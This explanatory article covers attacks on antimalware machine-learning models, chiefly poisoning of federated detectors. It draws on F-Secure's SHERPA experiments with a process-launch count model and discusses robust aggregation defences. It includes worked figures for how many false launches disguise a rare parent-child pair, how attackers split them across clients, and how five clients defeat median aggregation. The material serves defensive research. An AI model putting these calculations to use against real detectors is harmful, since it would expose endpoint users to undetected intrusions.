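# Attacks on antimalware models trained on users' machines and combined in the cloud

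## What runs on the user's machine, and what reaches the cloud?

Antimalware software finds and blocks malicious programs on computers and phones. Early products compared each file with a list of known malware. Current ones also rely on machine learning. The vendor gathers many harmless and malicious examples, and a training program adjusts a mathematical model until it tells most of them apart. The Finnish company F-Secure, whose business arm now trades as WithSecure, has used such models since 2006, according to WithSecure's *Two decades of AI in cybersecurity*.

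Security software rarely does all its detection on the endpoint, the computer or phone it runs on. Vendors divide the work differently between the endpoint and their own servers, the cloud. The division matters because an attacker can install the product and take apart everything on the endpoint's side. Even if the vendor trains the model alone, the attacker can study the product to look for malware that it misses. If endpoints take part in the training, the attacker can also send in misleading updates, which may cause the model to overlook an attack on every machine that uses it.

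### An unknown file and an unusual launch

When a user downloads a program that no vendor has seen before, software on the endpoint first measures the program's properties, called features. In a 2021 test of a neural network similar to the one in its product, the antivirus company Kaspersky used features such as the file's size, the number of functions it imports, statistics about its bytes and the text strings inside it. A classifier is a model that takes such features and returns a category, here harmless or malicious. It usually computes a score, and the product treats a file as malware if the score is above a threshold the vendor picks.

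Raising the threshold lowers both the true positive rate, which is the share of malicious files that the detector catches, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless files that it wrongly flags. Kaspersky set its threshold for a false positive rate of one in 100,000, and at that setting the network caught about 60% of the malware in the test collection. With a million harmless files and a thousand malicious ones, those rates would mean about ten false alarms and 400 missed pieces of malware. A vendor that wants so few false alarms needs other detectors to catch what the first one misses.

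Microsoft Defender Antivirus, the detector that comes with Windows, runs small models on the user's machine. When they cannot classify a file, Defender sends a short description of it to the cloud. According to Microsoft's documentation, this description can include hashes (short fingerprints of the file's contents), the file's signer, the address it came from and the process that started it. The cloud models often classify the file within milliseconds. If they cannot, the service can request the file itself, and by default Defender sends program files without asking the user. Microsoft's servers can then scan the file, run it in isolation and pass the results to further models.

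Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how a user in St. Petersburg downloaded FlashUtil.exe, newly released ransomware posing as a Flash update, at 11:17 on 24 October 2017. Several cloud models rated the file's description as suspicious, but not enough to block it. The service had the endpoint lock the file, upload it and wait, and the servers processed it within a few seconds.

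Some attacks bring no suspicious file and instead misuse programs already on the machine. Detecting them depends on behaviour, such as process launches, in which one running program (the parent) starts another (the child). Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and other programs often start the Windows command prompt. *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020), a study for F-Secure, explains that Word starting the command prompt is nevertheless very unusual and a strong sign of a phishing attack. Defender monitors behaviour on the endpoint, and suspicious sequences trigger cloud models that analyse the whole tree of parent and child processes. Microsoft also lists a cloud engine that examines suspicious command lines and can make the endpoint block a process before it starts. WithSecure's endpoint detection product sends more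 data to the cloud. Its clients stream process launches, file accesses and network connections there in real time, according to WithSecure (2025).

A file's bytes can contain signs of malware, but a program launch is unusual only in comparison with what other machines do, so detecting unusual launches requires statistics from many endpoints. The vendor can collect the raw events in one place, or have each endpoint compute its own statistics and send only those.

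### Four arrangements and what an attacker gains from each

The table groups designs by what leaves the user's machine. The attacker here owns one machine with the product installed and has not broken into the vendor's servers.

| Arrangement | Can read | Can change | Can query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished model runs on the endpoint | The model and the code that computes its features | Files, and the copy of the model on that machine | The model, offline and without limit |
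| The endpoint computes features and a cloud model scores them | The feature code, the features sent and the verdict, but not the model | Files, and the features that this machine sends | The cloud model, through scans that the vendor can log and limit |
| Whole files go to the cloud | The file and the verdict | Files, which the vendor may later use for training | The cloud service, more slowly and in the vendor's sight |
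| The endpoint trains a local model and uploads it | The local model, the training code and the merged model that comes back | The local data and the local model, and through them the merged model | The merged model, offline and without limit |

Products mix these arrangements. Defender can take a single file through the first three of them in a few seconds.

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows, and in 2021 Kaspersky linked these levels to where the parts of the detector run. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. This is realistic when the model is part of the software on the user's machine, because a skilled person can extract it. Kaspersky cites researchers at the firm Skylight, who reported such a case for the antivirus product Cylance. In a gray-box attack, the attacker knows how the product computes features and can get a verdict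 on any file by scanning it, but cannot see the model's parameters. This matches a design that computes features on the user's machine and runs the model in the cloud. In a black-box attack, both the features and the model stay on the vendor's side. Kaspersky considered this the hardest system to attack, but legal restrictions and traffic limits usually prevent a vendor from collecting every user's files as they appear.

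Local training gives an attacker both white-box knowledge of the model and some influence over how it develops. Someone who extracts a finished model from an endpoint also has full knowledge of it, but can alter only the copy on that machine. Sending false features to a cloud model gains the attacker little, because the wrong verdict comes back to a machine the attacker already controls. The cloud model is mainly useful to the attacker for testing attacks in advance.

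### Federated learning, step by step

Training on endpoints usually takes the form of federated learning, in which the participating machines, or clients, send models or changes to models and keep their raw data. Bi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning*, describe a typical round:

1. The server selects some of the available clients and sends them the current global model, with settings such as the number of passes to make over the data.
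2. Each client trains this model further on its own data. The result is its local model.
3. The client subtracts the global model from its local model, parameter by parameter, and uploads the difference, known as the update.
4. The server combines the updates by a fixed rule, the aggregation, and adds the result to the global model. Then the next round begins.

The most common rule is Federated Averaging, a weighted mean. Let θ stand for the parameters of the global model, Δᵢ for the update from client i, and mᵢ for the number of training examples behind that update. With n clients, the new global model is

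θ′ = θ + η × (m₁Δ₁ + m₂Δ₂ + … + mₙΔₙ) / (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

where η is a step size that the server chooses and that plain averaging leaves at 1.

Suppose a hypothetical model has a single parameter, the weight it gives to Word starting the command prompt. A higher weight makes the model treat the launch as more suspicious. The weight starts at 0.50, and three clients train the model. Client A has 100 examples and sends an update of +0.10, client B has 200 and sends +0.15, and client C has 100 and sends +0.08. The server multiplies each update by the client's number of examples, adds the results (10 + 30 + 8 = 48), and divides by the total of 400 examples to get +0.12. The new weight is 0.62.

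If an attacker controls client C and wants the launch to add nothing to the score on any machine, the weight must become zero. This requires an average update of −0.50, and so a weighted sum of −200. A and B still contribute +40, so C must contribute −240. Because C has 100 examples, its update must be −2.40. The server computes (10 + 30 − 240) / 400 = −0.50 and sends every client a model with a weight of zero.

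An update of −2.40 is thirty times the size of C's honest one, and a server that inspects individual updates could detect it. But clients also report their own example counts, and if the server accepts these unchecked, C can claim 1,600 examples and get the same result with an update of about −0.62. The attack becomes harder with more honest clients. When all clients carry equal weight, the false update that a single attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of clients. The server can also use robust aggregation, which limits the effect of extreme contributions. For example, it could take the median of the updates, which for +0.10, +0.15 and −2.40 is +0.10.

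Bi and colleagues distinguish cross-device training, which involves many thousands of phones or similar machines, from cross-silo training, which involves perhaps a hundred or fewer organisations under contract. Malicious participants are more likely in cross-device training, the category that includes consumer antivirus products.

Federated learning can use models other than neural networks and combine them in ways other than averaging. In the F-Secure study of 2020, for example, the model on each machine was a table of launch counts, and the server combined these tables into one large table.

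### Poisoning and evasion

Client C's attack is a form of poisoning, which means corrupting training so that the trained model makes errors. The attacker edited the update directly, which Bi and colleagues call model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker falsifies the examples on the client, for instance by labelling malware as harmless, and lets the normal training code produce the bad update. Editing the update gives the attacker finer control, but falsifying data requires no tampering with the training software.

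Poisoning attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, and a targeted one lowers it for particular classes. A backdoor makes the model fail only on inputs that contain a pattern the attacker chose. The backdoor is the most useful to someone who wants to get one piece of malware past the model, because accuracy on ordinary files stays normal and a routine accuracy test would not reveal it.

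In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the malware until an already trained model classifies it as harmless. Kaspersky's 2021 test was an evasion attack, because the company changed files and never touched the training of the model under attack. The detector misclassifies the altered file but the model itself is unchanged, whereas a poisoned model affects every user. Kirichenko and colleagues stress that the vendor cannot repair a poisoned model without retraining it on clean data.

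Poisoning and evasion can serve the same goal. In the three-client example, a poisoner makes it look ordinary for Word to launch the command prompt, while an evader would look for a way to do the same work without that launch. The evader can start at once, but the poisoner has to act before training and then wait for the next global model.

### Reasons to train on the endpoint

Letting customers' machines take part in training carries these risks, but the F-Secure study names three benefits. A local model is typically much smaller than the data it was trained on, so machines upload less. Sensitive data stay with their owner. Modern computers and phones also often have spare processing power, so they can do some of the work that the vendor's servers would otherwise do.

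Later research focuses most on privacy. Bi and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, California's Consumer Privacy Act, and the limits that Android and iOS place on what apps may collect. But detectors also need fresh data, because they become less accurate as malware changes. Logs of what apps do while they run are one example of useful data that is hard to collect. Producing them on a server takes substantial resources, while those on users' phones are plentiful but private. *Federated Cyber Defense* (2025) makes a similar case for ransomware detection in finance, healthcare and manufacturing, where confidentiality rules hinder pooling data. *FedCRI* proposes using models to share knowledge about risks on mobile devices, partly because a model is smaller and simpler to share than the observations behind it.

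Keeping training data on the user's machine improves privacy but doesn't guarantee it. Someone who obtains a client's update can sometimes reconstruct parts of the client's training data or work out whether it included a particular record. Secure aggregation protocols address this by letting the server compute the combined update without access to the individual ones. However, this makes it harder to defend against poisoning, because the server can't inspect client C's update and detect that it is thirty times too large.

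Another difficulty is that clients see different data. Botacin and Gomes note in *Cross-Regional Malware Detection via Model Distilling and Federated Learning* that antivirus companies work with different data in different countries and face tighter performance limits on the endpoint than on their servers. Training data whose distribution differs from client to client is called non-i.i.d. (not independent and identically distributed). It can make training unstable and lead honest clients to send unusual updates.

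### What current products do

Vendors' public documentation mostly describes the designs in the first three rows of the table. Trend Micro's *Predictive Machine Learning*, a help page for its small-business product, gives the plainest example of local features with a cloud model. The agent on the user's machine extracts features from an unknown or rare file and sends a report to an engine in the cloud, which returns a probability score and the likely type of malware. Apex One, Trend Micro's product for larger companies, is documented as using the same design.

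Google Play Protect, the malware scanner on Android phones, does more on the device. When a user installs an app from outside Google's store, the phone checks it with on-device machine learning, among other techniques. If the app is new to Play Protect and the check finds nothing malicious, Play Protect recommends a deeper scan, and with the user's consent the phone uploads the app's data for analysis, according to Google's *On-device protections*. Live threat detection, introduced in 2024, watches how installed apps use sensitive permissions and interact with other apps. According to Google's *I/O 2024* (2024), this analysis runs on the phone in the Private Compute Core, a protected part of Android. Play Protect can then send a suspicious app to Google for review. Google (2025) extended the feature to apps that hide or change their icons.

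Other vendors say they train their models on their own data. Cisco uses data from Talos, its threat research group, for the models in Secure Endpoint, and Palo Alto Networks uses data from WildFire, its malware analysis service, for the local file analysis in Cortex XDR. In both cases, the endpoint uses a model that the vendor has trained.

Federated learning already works on phones. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) lists it among the services that Android offers to components of the Private Compute Core, and the notes to Google's *Federated Compute* state that parts of the code were in production use in December 2022. The software it needs is therefore on the same phones as live threat detection, and in the same protected environment. But no known public document links federated learning to the training of Play Protect's malware models.

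The closest thing to a shipping antimalware product that trains on customers' machines is F-Secure's Rapid Detection and Response. In December 2019, F-Secure's head of artificial intelligence announced in *Project Blackfin has launched* (Aksela, 2019) that the product now contained "tailored local anomaly detection models" that operate together and share a global view. Blackfin was F-Secure's research programme on cooperating software agents. SecurityWeek's *Ongoing Research Project Examines Application of AI to Cybersecurity* described its aim as an agent on each machine that becomes expert in the normal use of that machine.

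This does not document federated learning. Aksela did not say where the training took place, or whether the endpoints uploaded local models for a server to merge. WithSecure's *Project Blackfin* mentions federated learning only as one common way for agents to share knowledge. In 2026 the company wrote that the first results of Blackfin were part of its current product, but again did not describe endpoints uploading local models. WithSecure's *Revolutionizing AI in cyber security* lists an on-device engine that handles "host-unique noise" to prevent false alarms on machines that compile software. Such an engine could adapt to its host without sending anything back, as could a component that Kaspersky (2025) advertises with "automated adaptation based on user activity analysis".

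As far as is known, no public document describes an antimalware product that trains models on customers' machines, uploads them and sends back a merged model. A company could still be doing this without disclosing it, because security companies have reason to keep such details secret. The 2025 overview of WithSecure's product, for example, opens with a notice that it leaves some details out to prevent targeted attacks.

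## How can one machine poison a model built from hundreds?

In 2020, researchers at F-Secure took a day of program-launch records from 247 real machines, falsified one machine's contribution, and got the shared model to rate suspicious launches as more ordinary than they were. The study was part of SHERPA, an EU-funded project on how AI and big data affect ethics and human rights. Kirichenko and Marchal (2020) published it in September in *D3.5 Technical Options and Interventions (Interim report)*, and Kirichenko and colleagues summarised it in October. No more detailed public test of such an attack on a security company's own data is known.

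### A model that counts launches

The model, called Process Launch Distribution, looks for two common programs in an uncommon combination, such as Word starting the command prompt. Installers and updates often start rare programs, so a rare program alone does not make a launch suspicious. The model therefore compares how often a pair of programs occurs with how often it would occur by chance. Other companies were working on similar signals; *ProblemChild* (2020), for example, presents a detector for rare parent-child pairs that learns from labelled examples of malicious and harmless launches.

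Each client's table of launch counts, its local model, has one row for every pair it has seen. Four counts follow from it:

- J, the number of times the parent started this child
- P, the number of times the parent started any program
- C, the number of times any program started the child
- N, the total number of launches

Without smoothing, the score of a pair is

score = (J/N) / ((P/N) × (C/N)) = J × N / (P × C)

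Chance alone would produce about P × C / N launches of the pair, and the score is the actual count divided by that number. A score of 1 means the pair occurs as often as it would by chance, and a score near zero means it is far rarer. The logarithm of this ratio is pointwise mutual information, a standard statistical measure. F-Secure's model leaves out the logarithm, so scores do not normally fall below zero.

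Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, give the exact formula, which adds constants to smooth the result when counts are small:

score = ((J + α₁)/(N + β₁)) / (((P + α₂)/(N + β₂)) × ((C + α₃)/(N + β₃)))

The server builds the global model by adding the clients' tables row by row. If Jᵢ is the count that client i reports for a pair, then

J(global) = J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ

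It then computes every pair's score from the combined table and sorts the launches from highest score to lowest. The first 90% fall into anomaly category 1, the least suspicious. The next 9% fall into category 10, the next 0.9% into category 20, and so on. Every client receives the finished model and uses it to rate new launches.

Adding raw counts gives busy machines more influence. The 247 clients reported 22,478,835 launches of 41,975 different pairs in 24 hours. The average was 91,007 launches per client, but one client reported 5,610,402, a quarter of the total. Without that machine, the average would have been about 68,600. Compiling software can start thousands of short-lived programs, so such numbers can be legitimate, and the server cannot reject a table merely for being large.

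### What the attacker knows and wants

The attacker in the study has found a weakness in a common program and plans to exploit it on other people's machines to start a second common program. The first program rarely starts the second, so the model would rate the launch as highly suspicious. The attacker wants to change that rating before the intrusion begins.

The attacker controls one client and can upload any table from it. The attacker can also read the previous global model, because the server sends it to every client. But the attacker can't see what the other 246 clients will report next, and so has to estimate the next global model from the last one. Kirichenko and colleagues allowed the attacker only one upload, in one training round. They also assumed that the attacker would keep the changes small, since a server might notice a heavily altered table.

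An example with invented numbers shows how little the attacker may need to change. Suppose the global model contains 22.5 million launches. In these, the parent started other programs 50,000 times, other programs started the child 100,000 times, and the parent started the child once. If programs were paired at random, the parent would be expected to start the child about 222 times (50,000 × 100,000 / 22,500,000). The pair's score is therefore 1 / 222, or about 0.0045.

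Now the attacker adds k false launches of the pair to the local table. This raises all four counts, and the score becomes

(1 + k) × (22,500,000 + k) / ((50,000 + k) × (100,000 + k))

The score reaches 1 when k is about 223, or roughly 0.25% of the launches that an average client in the study reported in a day. Whether a score of 1 is high enough to avoid an alert depends on the category thresholds.

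The formula also shows that an attacker needs few false launches to disguise a pair when either program is fairly uncommon, because the number needed grows with P × C / N. Adding honest clients does not always raise that number. If the fleet doubles but the parent runs only on the original machines, P stays the same while C and N double, so the attacker needs no more false launches than before.

### Raising the count of the target pair

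The simplest of the three attacks works as in the example. Kirichenko and colleagues picked ten suspicious pairs at random, used the current global model to calculate how many launches each would need to reach a less suspicious category, and wrote that number into one client's table. The exact number worked in about half the cases, and the attack always succeeded when they increased the number by 20%.

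The attack should succeed about half the time if the honest counts are as likely to rise as to fall between two rounds. Suppose the honest machines in the invented example report 55,000 launches by the parent and 105,000 of the child in the next round, with the total unchanged. The 223 false launches then give a score of only 0.87. With the 20% margin, the attacker sends 268, and the score is 1.04.

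The cost varied greatly from pair to pair, as figures from Kirichenko and colleagues show:

| Parent and child | Category the attacker aimed for | False launches |
|---|---|---|
| fshoster32.exe starts chrome.exe | 20 | 410 |
| fshoster32.exe starts chrome.exe | 1 | 3,244 |
| postgres.exe starts conhost.exe | 20 | 13,683 |
| postgres.exe starts conhost.exe | 1 | 145,920 |

The researchers added these launches to the table of a client that had reported 93,423 launches in its last normal round. Adding 410 launches barely changes that total, while adding 145,920 makes it more than twice as large.

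The attack also worked on a much larger fleet. Marchal and colleagues repeated it in September 2020 with 3,149 local models, only one of them poisoned. They chose five pairs that honest clients had reported between 2 and 24 times in total, and aimed to get each into category 1. Four pairs reached it, and the fifth reached the next category up. The final counts for four pairs were between about 14,000 and 86,000. The fifth pair, in which the command prompt starts a file-archiving program, needed almost 2.7 million.

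Few machines could report 2.7 million extra launches without standing out, but an attacker with several clients can divide the false launches among them because the server only adds them up. With 30 clients, each would report about 90,000. Marchal and colleagues considered an attacker with a few dozen clients realistic, though they noted that breaking into machines or buying licences for new ones costs money.

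### Lowering the counts of the parent and child

A pair's score also rises if its parent and child appear less common. The attacker cannot stop honest clients from reporting these programs, so it can lower the totals only by reporting negative counts. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this worked in 70% of cases when they aimed for category 1 and in 80% when they aimed for category 20.

The changes had to be drastic, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. In the invented example, the attacker could reach a score of 1 by reporting false counts of about −46,700 for the parent and −93,300 for the child, which would cut their totals from 50,000 to about 3,300 and from 100,000 to about 6,700. The result is also hard to control. If the honest clients report only 46,000 launches by the parent in the next round, its total and the score both fall below zero. The researchers saw some scores become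 negative, and the model put those launches in category 90, its most suspicious.

A machine cannot start a program a negative number of times, so a server can stop this attack by rejecting any table that contains a negative count. Marchal and colleagues left the attack out of their later tests for that reason.

### Moving the thresholds instead of the score

In the third attack, the attacker adds launches that are more unusual than the target pair. A launch's category depends on how it ranks among all launches, so the additions can make the target look less unusual without changing its count.

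Kirichenko and colleagues combined the 100 parents and the 100 children with the highest counts into all 10,000 possible pairs. They kept the pairs that scored lower than the target and added launches of these pairs to the attacker's table, keeping each count small enough that the pair still scored below the target. These launches filled the bottom of the ranking and pushed the thresholds below the target.

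The size of the global model determines how many launches this takes. The researchers estimated that reaching category 1 would require false launches equal to about 10% of the total, and reaching category 10 about 1%. The last two rows of this table continue the same arithmetic:

| Category to reach | Share of launches that must score below the target | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2,200,000 |
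| 10 | 1% | 220,000 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 22,000 |
| 30 | 0.01% | 2,200 |

The two experiments fit these figures. For fshoster32.exe starting chrome.exe, the researchers added 9,047 launches of the 616 suitable pairs they found, about 15 per pair, and the target moved from category 50 to 30. For OfficeClickToRun.exe starting rundll32.exe, they added 345,466 launches of 3,258 pairs, and the target moved from category 40 to 10. In both cases, the honest clients had reported the target pair only once.

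The attacker gains some secrecy because the false table omits the launch planned for the intrusion. The 9,047 launches, about a tenth of an average client's daily total, changed the distribution of scores so slightly that ordinary shifts in what people run could explain it. The 345,466 launches, however, made very low scores about 30 times as common, which a server could notice by comparing the thresholds of successive models. Only an unusually busy client could send that many without its own total looking odd.

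This attack also affects more than its target. Categories follow the order of the scores, so every pair that scores higher than the target ends up in the target's category or a less suspicious one. After the second experiment, all of those pairs were in category 10 or 1, including any that other intruders might use.

### The effect on other machines

Poisoning the model gives the attacker the same result as a successful evasion on every client. The attacker can carry out the original plan, and each machine that has received the poisoned model rates the launch as less suspicious.

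The poisoning may be temporary, because in this design the server builds each global model from scratch using recent launches. The false counts drop out once the attacker's client stops reporting them, so the attacker must either act before they drop out or keep sending them.

The effect of a changed category depends on how the product uses it. Categories 50 and above covered the lowest-scoring 0.001% of launches, or about 225 a day on the 247 machines. Categories 30 and above covered about 22,000 a day. Analysts could look through 225 launches a day but not 22,000, so they may never see a launch that moves from 50 to 30, even though the model still ranks it among the rarest 0.1%.

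Later work supports the point that ranking matters. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detection systems in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure. One set of fixed rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 a day, the same rules found 1% of the attacks. Some other detectors in that test flag pairs they have never seen together, much as F-Secure's model flags rare pairs.

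F-Secure's researchers counted an attack as successful when the category changed as planned. They did not run an intrusion on a machine with the poisoned model, so their results do not show whether an alert would have disappeared in practice, or whether another part of the product would have caught the intruder. They also edited recorded tables directly, so they did not have to get false data past a working product's protections. Ten pairs are too few to give precise success rates.

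The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind on their model. *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* (Patel, 2021) argues that the same techniques apply to essentially any model that scores events, sorts the scores with thresholds and learns from many clients. The formula supports this for models that add up unchecked counts. Combining the tables differently, or filtering out suspicious ones first, changes the result.

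### Poisoning a detector slowly

A server that compares each client's table with its earlier ones might detect a sudden change. An attacker could try to avoid detection by changing the table gradually, which researchers call a boiling-frog attack. The F-Secure team did not test this approach.

The detector is vulnerable because it has to adapt. People install new programs and change how they work, so a detector that never updated its model of normal behaviour would raise more and more false alarms. *Protection of an information system by artificial intelligence* (2018), a French paper on detectors that learn users' habits, says that hostile behaviour gradually becomes the norm if it goes on long enough, and calls this an intrinsic flaw of the method.

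Suppose a simple detector averages past measurements to find the centre of normal behaviour, and accepts any new measurement within a distance r of that centre. The attacker submits a point just inside the limit. The detector accepts it and includes it in the average, which moves the centre slightly towards the attacker's goal. The next point can then lie a little further out.

How long this takes depends largely on how many past measurements the detector keeps. Say it starts with 1,000, and the attacker wants to move the centre by three times r. If the detector keeps every measurement, each new point counts for less than the last, and the attacker needs about 19,000 points. If it discards an old measurement for each new one, and the discarded ones lie at the centre on average, about 3,000 points are enough. Both figures assume that no honest measurements arrive in the meantime, since those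 would pull the centre back. Nelson and Joseph analysed unlimited memory in 2006. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) extended the analysis to limited memory and checked it on real web traffic and attacks.

F-Secure's model uses a sliding window of recent launches, so it too discards old data. This eventually removes false counts, but it also means that an attacker does not have to outweigh years of genuine data.

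Gradual poisoning does not always succeed. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found that it was hard to mislead detectors for industrial control systems this way. The detectors were neural networks that learn to reproduce normal sensor readings and treat a large error as a sign of attack. The researchers retrained the network after each step, adding the new poisoned readings to the existing data. The detectors may have resisted partly because sensor readings from a physical process depend on one another in ways that the counts in a table of program launches do not.

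*The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studied slow changes in the sensor readings of simulated robots. Below a certain rate of change, the detectors absorbed the drift and never raised an alarm. At a moderate rate, one robot fell over after an average of 25 steps, before any detector had reacted. The experiment involved no attacker or malware, so its numbers are little evidence of how antimalware products would perform. But it illustrates that damage can happen before a detector has enough evidence to raise an alarm.

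Slow poisoning is hard to detect partly because honest behaviour also changes. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) distinguishes scattered false examples from ones that form a consistent pattern. An outlier filter may remove the scattered examples, but a consistent pattern can be mistaken for a real change in the data. To create such a pattern, the attacker needs to know a good deal about the real data.

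Retraining on data from many clients gives attackers the same opening. *DÏoT* (2018) describes a federated system that learns the normal network traffic of internet-connected devices through gateways in users' homes. Its designers assumed that new devices are clean, so the first model would be sound. They acknowledged that an attacker could poison later rounds, and that a malicious user with physical access to a gateway could tamper with it. *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021), a survey, reports that Nguyen and colleagues poisoned a federated detector for such devices in 2020, slowly creating a backdoor by adding small amounts of malicious traffic to its training data.

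### Other poisoned baselines on endpoints

No known study has repeated the F-Secure attacks on another company's launch data, but researchers have tested other detectors that learn what is normal on a machine.

*Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* (Zhang, Cushing and Grosso, 2022) studies a detector that monitors system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. The detector learns a boundary around normal patterns and treats anything outside it as an attack. In their design, a central system retrains the detector with records from several endpoints. The researchers added records of real attacks to the training data as if they were normal, 5 to 20 for every 100 normal records.

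Adding the attack records furthest from the boundary did the most damage. Fewer than 10 of them per 100 normal records could reduce the detector's accuracy to 50%, which was no better than guessing because half of the test records were attacks. The researchers assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model. They found that a filter could undo most of the damage.

These proportions are far larger than in the F-Secure study, where 410 false launches among 22.5 million, or about one in 55,000, changed the rating of a chosen pair. Zhang and colleagues measured the detector's accuracy on all kinds of behaviour, whereas F-Secure's attacker needed to make only one launch look normal. Small shares can also be enough against trained classifiers. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) created a backdoor by poisoning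 0.001% of the training data.

Many recent detectors use provenance graphs, which record how the processes, files and network connections on a machine affect one another. *Kairos* (2023), which presents one such detector, calls poisoning a serious threat to every system that learns normal behaviour. The paper identifies only one provenance detector, SIGL, that had been tested in depth against poisoning, and SIGL works on a much smaller scale. ShadeWatcher's developers had included a day of attack data in that detector's training, and it could still detect an attack on the second day.

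The effect of poisoning depends partly on how much a detector relies on learned behaviour. *Incorporating Gradients to Rules* (2024) presents CAPTAIN, which detects attacks with cautious fixed rules and uses normal data only to reduce false alarms. When the researchers mixed malicious events into those data, the training method still favoured cautious settings, which limited the effect. F-Secure's model has no such rules, because its scores come entirely from the counts.

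An attacker can sometimes poison the model without editing any data. *MirGuard* (2025) assumes that the software recording events on the machine is trustworthy, but that an attacker can still get crafted events into its logs while the detector is learning. F-Secure's attacker could do something similar by actually starting the target programs a few hundred times. The client would then upload an accurate table of launches.

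Malicious activity can also enter the training data by accident. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) describes a test on industrial systems in which an intruder had been on a machine before anyone installed a detector. The researchers trained several detectors on four days of records that included the intruder's activity, then tested them on records from another day. One detector, Nodlink, still raised alarms. The intruder had not tried to influence the training, so the result is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks.

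Detectors still commonly assume an initial period without attacks. *ProvAgent* (2026) uses this period to learn how each program normally behaves, but acknowledges that the assumption is a problem when someone may already have broken in. It suggests future work on federated learning to build shared baselines across "trusted deployments". A consumer antivirus company could not easily assume that its deployments are trusted, because anyone can install its product.

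## Can the server pick out poisoned local models?

To protect the merging step, the server can either combine the tables by a rule that limits extreme contributions, called robust aggregation, or filter out suspicious tables and combine the rest. F-Secure's researchers tested both approaches in October 2020, in a second SHERPA study of the process-launch model. Five attackers among more than 3,000 clients defeated nearly every aggregation rule tested. A filter designed for this model caught almost all of the poisoned tables, though no attacker in the study tried to evade it.

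Marchal and colleagues used the same 3,149 tables and five rare target pairs as in their September test of the count-raising attack. Between one and five honest clients had reported each pair. The researchers also tried moving the thresholds by adding even rarer launches.

The study numbers its anomaly categories from 1 to 10, whereas the first study used 1, 10, 20 and so on. Category 2 therefore matches the earlier category 10, and category 6 matches category 50. Without poisoning, one target pair was in category 7 and the other four were in category 6.

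### Median, trimmed mean and weight normalisation

The median of a list of numbers is the middle one after sorting. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed training in which the server takes the median of each parameter separately. "Byzantine" is the technical term for a machine that may send anything at all. They also analysed the trimmed mean. For each parameter, the server sorts the values from all m clients, removes the largest and the smallest share β, and averages the rest:

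trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β) × m)

With ten clients and β at 20%, the server drops the two highest and two lowest values and averages the other six.

Unlike a plain average, these two rules limit how far a malicious client can move the result. Suppose each of m machines holds n examples, and a share α of the machines is malicious. Yin and colleagues proved that, for one well-behaved class of training problems, no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

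α/√n + 1/√(n × m)

The first term comes from the attackers and the second from the limited amount of data. With 100 machines, ten of them attackers, and 10,000 examples on each, both terms equal 0.001, so the attackers roughly double the error that would remain without them. The trimmed mean comes close to this limit, and so does the median if each machine has at least about as many examples as there are machines. The proof assumes that all honest machines draw their examples from the same distribution.

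*FedRAD* (2021) gives a small example that favors the median. Ten clients report the values 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, so the average and the median are both 3. If four of them instead report numbers around 1,000, the average rises to 403 but the median stays at 3.

Launch counts look very different from these ten values, because most pairs in the F-Secure data appeared on fewer than ten of the 3,149 machines. The study's formula takes the median over all clients so, read literally, it would give a count of zero to any pair that fewer than half of them report. Five attackers could not change that, but the model would also lose the rare pairs it is meant to rank.

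The published totals fit a different calculation, in which the server took the median among only the clients that reported the pair, then multiplied it by the number of those clients. For the trimmed mean, the server dropped the largest 10%, 30% or 50% of the reported counts and added up the rest. It did not trim the low end, since most clients already report zero for most pairs.

The third rule, weight normalisation, converts each table of counts into shares that add up to 1, so a machine with five million launches has no more influence than one with 50,000. The researchers combined this rule with 10% trimming.

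### One attacker, then five

The table shows how many of the five target pairs stayed in category 4 or higher when attackers tried to raise them to category 1. The figures come from Marchal and colleagues.

| Rule | One attacker | Five attackers | Ten attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight normalisation | 0 | 0 | not tested |
| Trimmed mean, 10% | 0 | 0 | not tested |
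| Trimmed mean, 30% | 3 | 0 | not tested |
| Trimmed mean, 50% | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Trimming 10% did nothing against a single attacker because at most six clients reported any one of these pairs, and 10% of six tables is less than one. Weight normalisation can even help the attacker, since it shrinks the contributions of busy honest machines. The command prompt starting cabarc.exe took almost 2.7 million launches to reach category 1 with plain addition, but under normalisation it got there with a final count of only about 40,000.

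The same pair shows how five attackers defeat the median. Three honest clients reported it, and the published totals imply that their counts were 1, 8 and 15. When one attacker added a fourth, very large count, the calculation evidently took the lower of the two middle values, 8, and multiplied it by the four reporting clients to get 32. The pair stayed in category 5.

With five attackers, the server received eight counts for the pair: 1, 8, 15, and five of 19,198. Both middle values were now 19,198, so the total came to 153,584 and the pair moved to category 1. The attackers were only 0.16% of all clients, but they were five of the eight that reported this pair. A rule that assumes an honest majority needs that majority among the clients reporting each pair, and attackers can easily outnumber honest clients when a pair is rare.

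With five attackers, the only pair that did not reach category 1 was Teams.exe starting OUTLOOK.EXE. Five honest clients had each reported it once, so there were as many honest values as attacker values, and the lower of the two middle values was an honest one. With ten attackers, this pair reached category 1 too.

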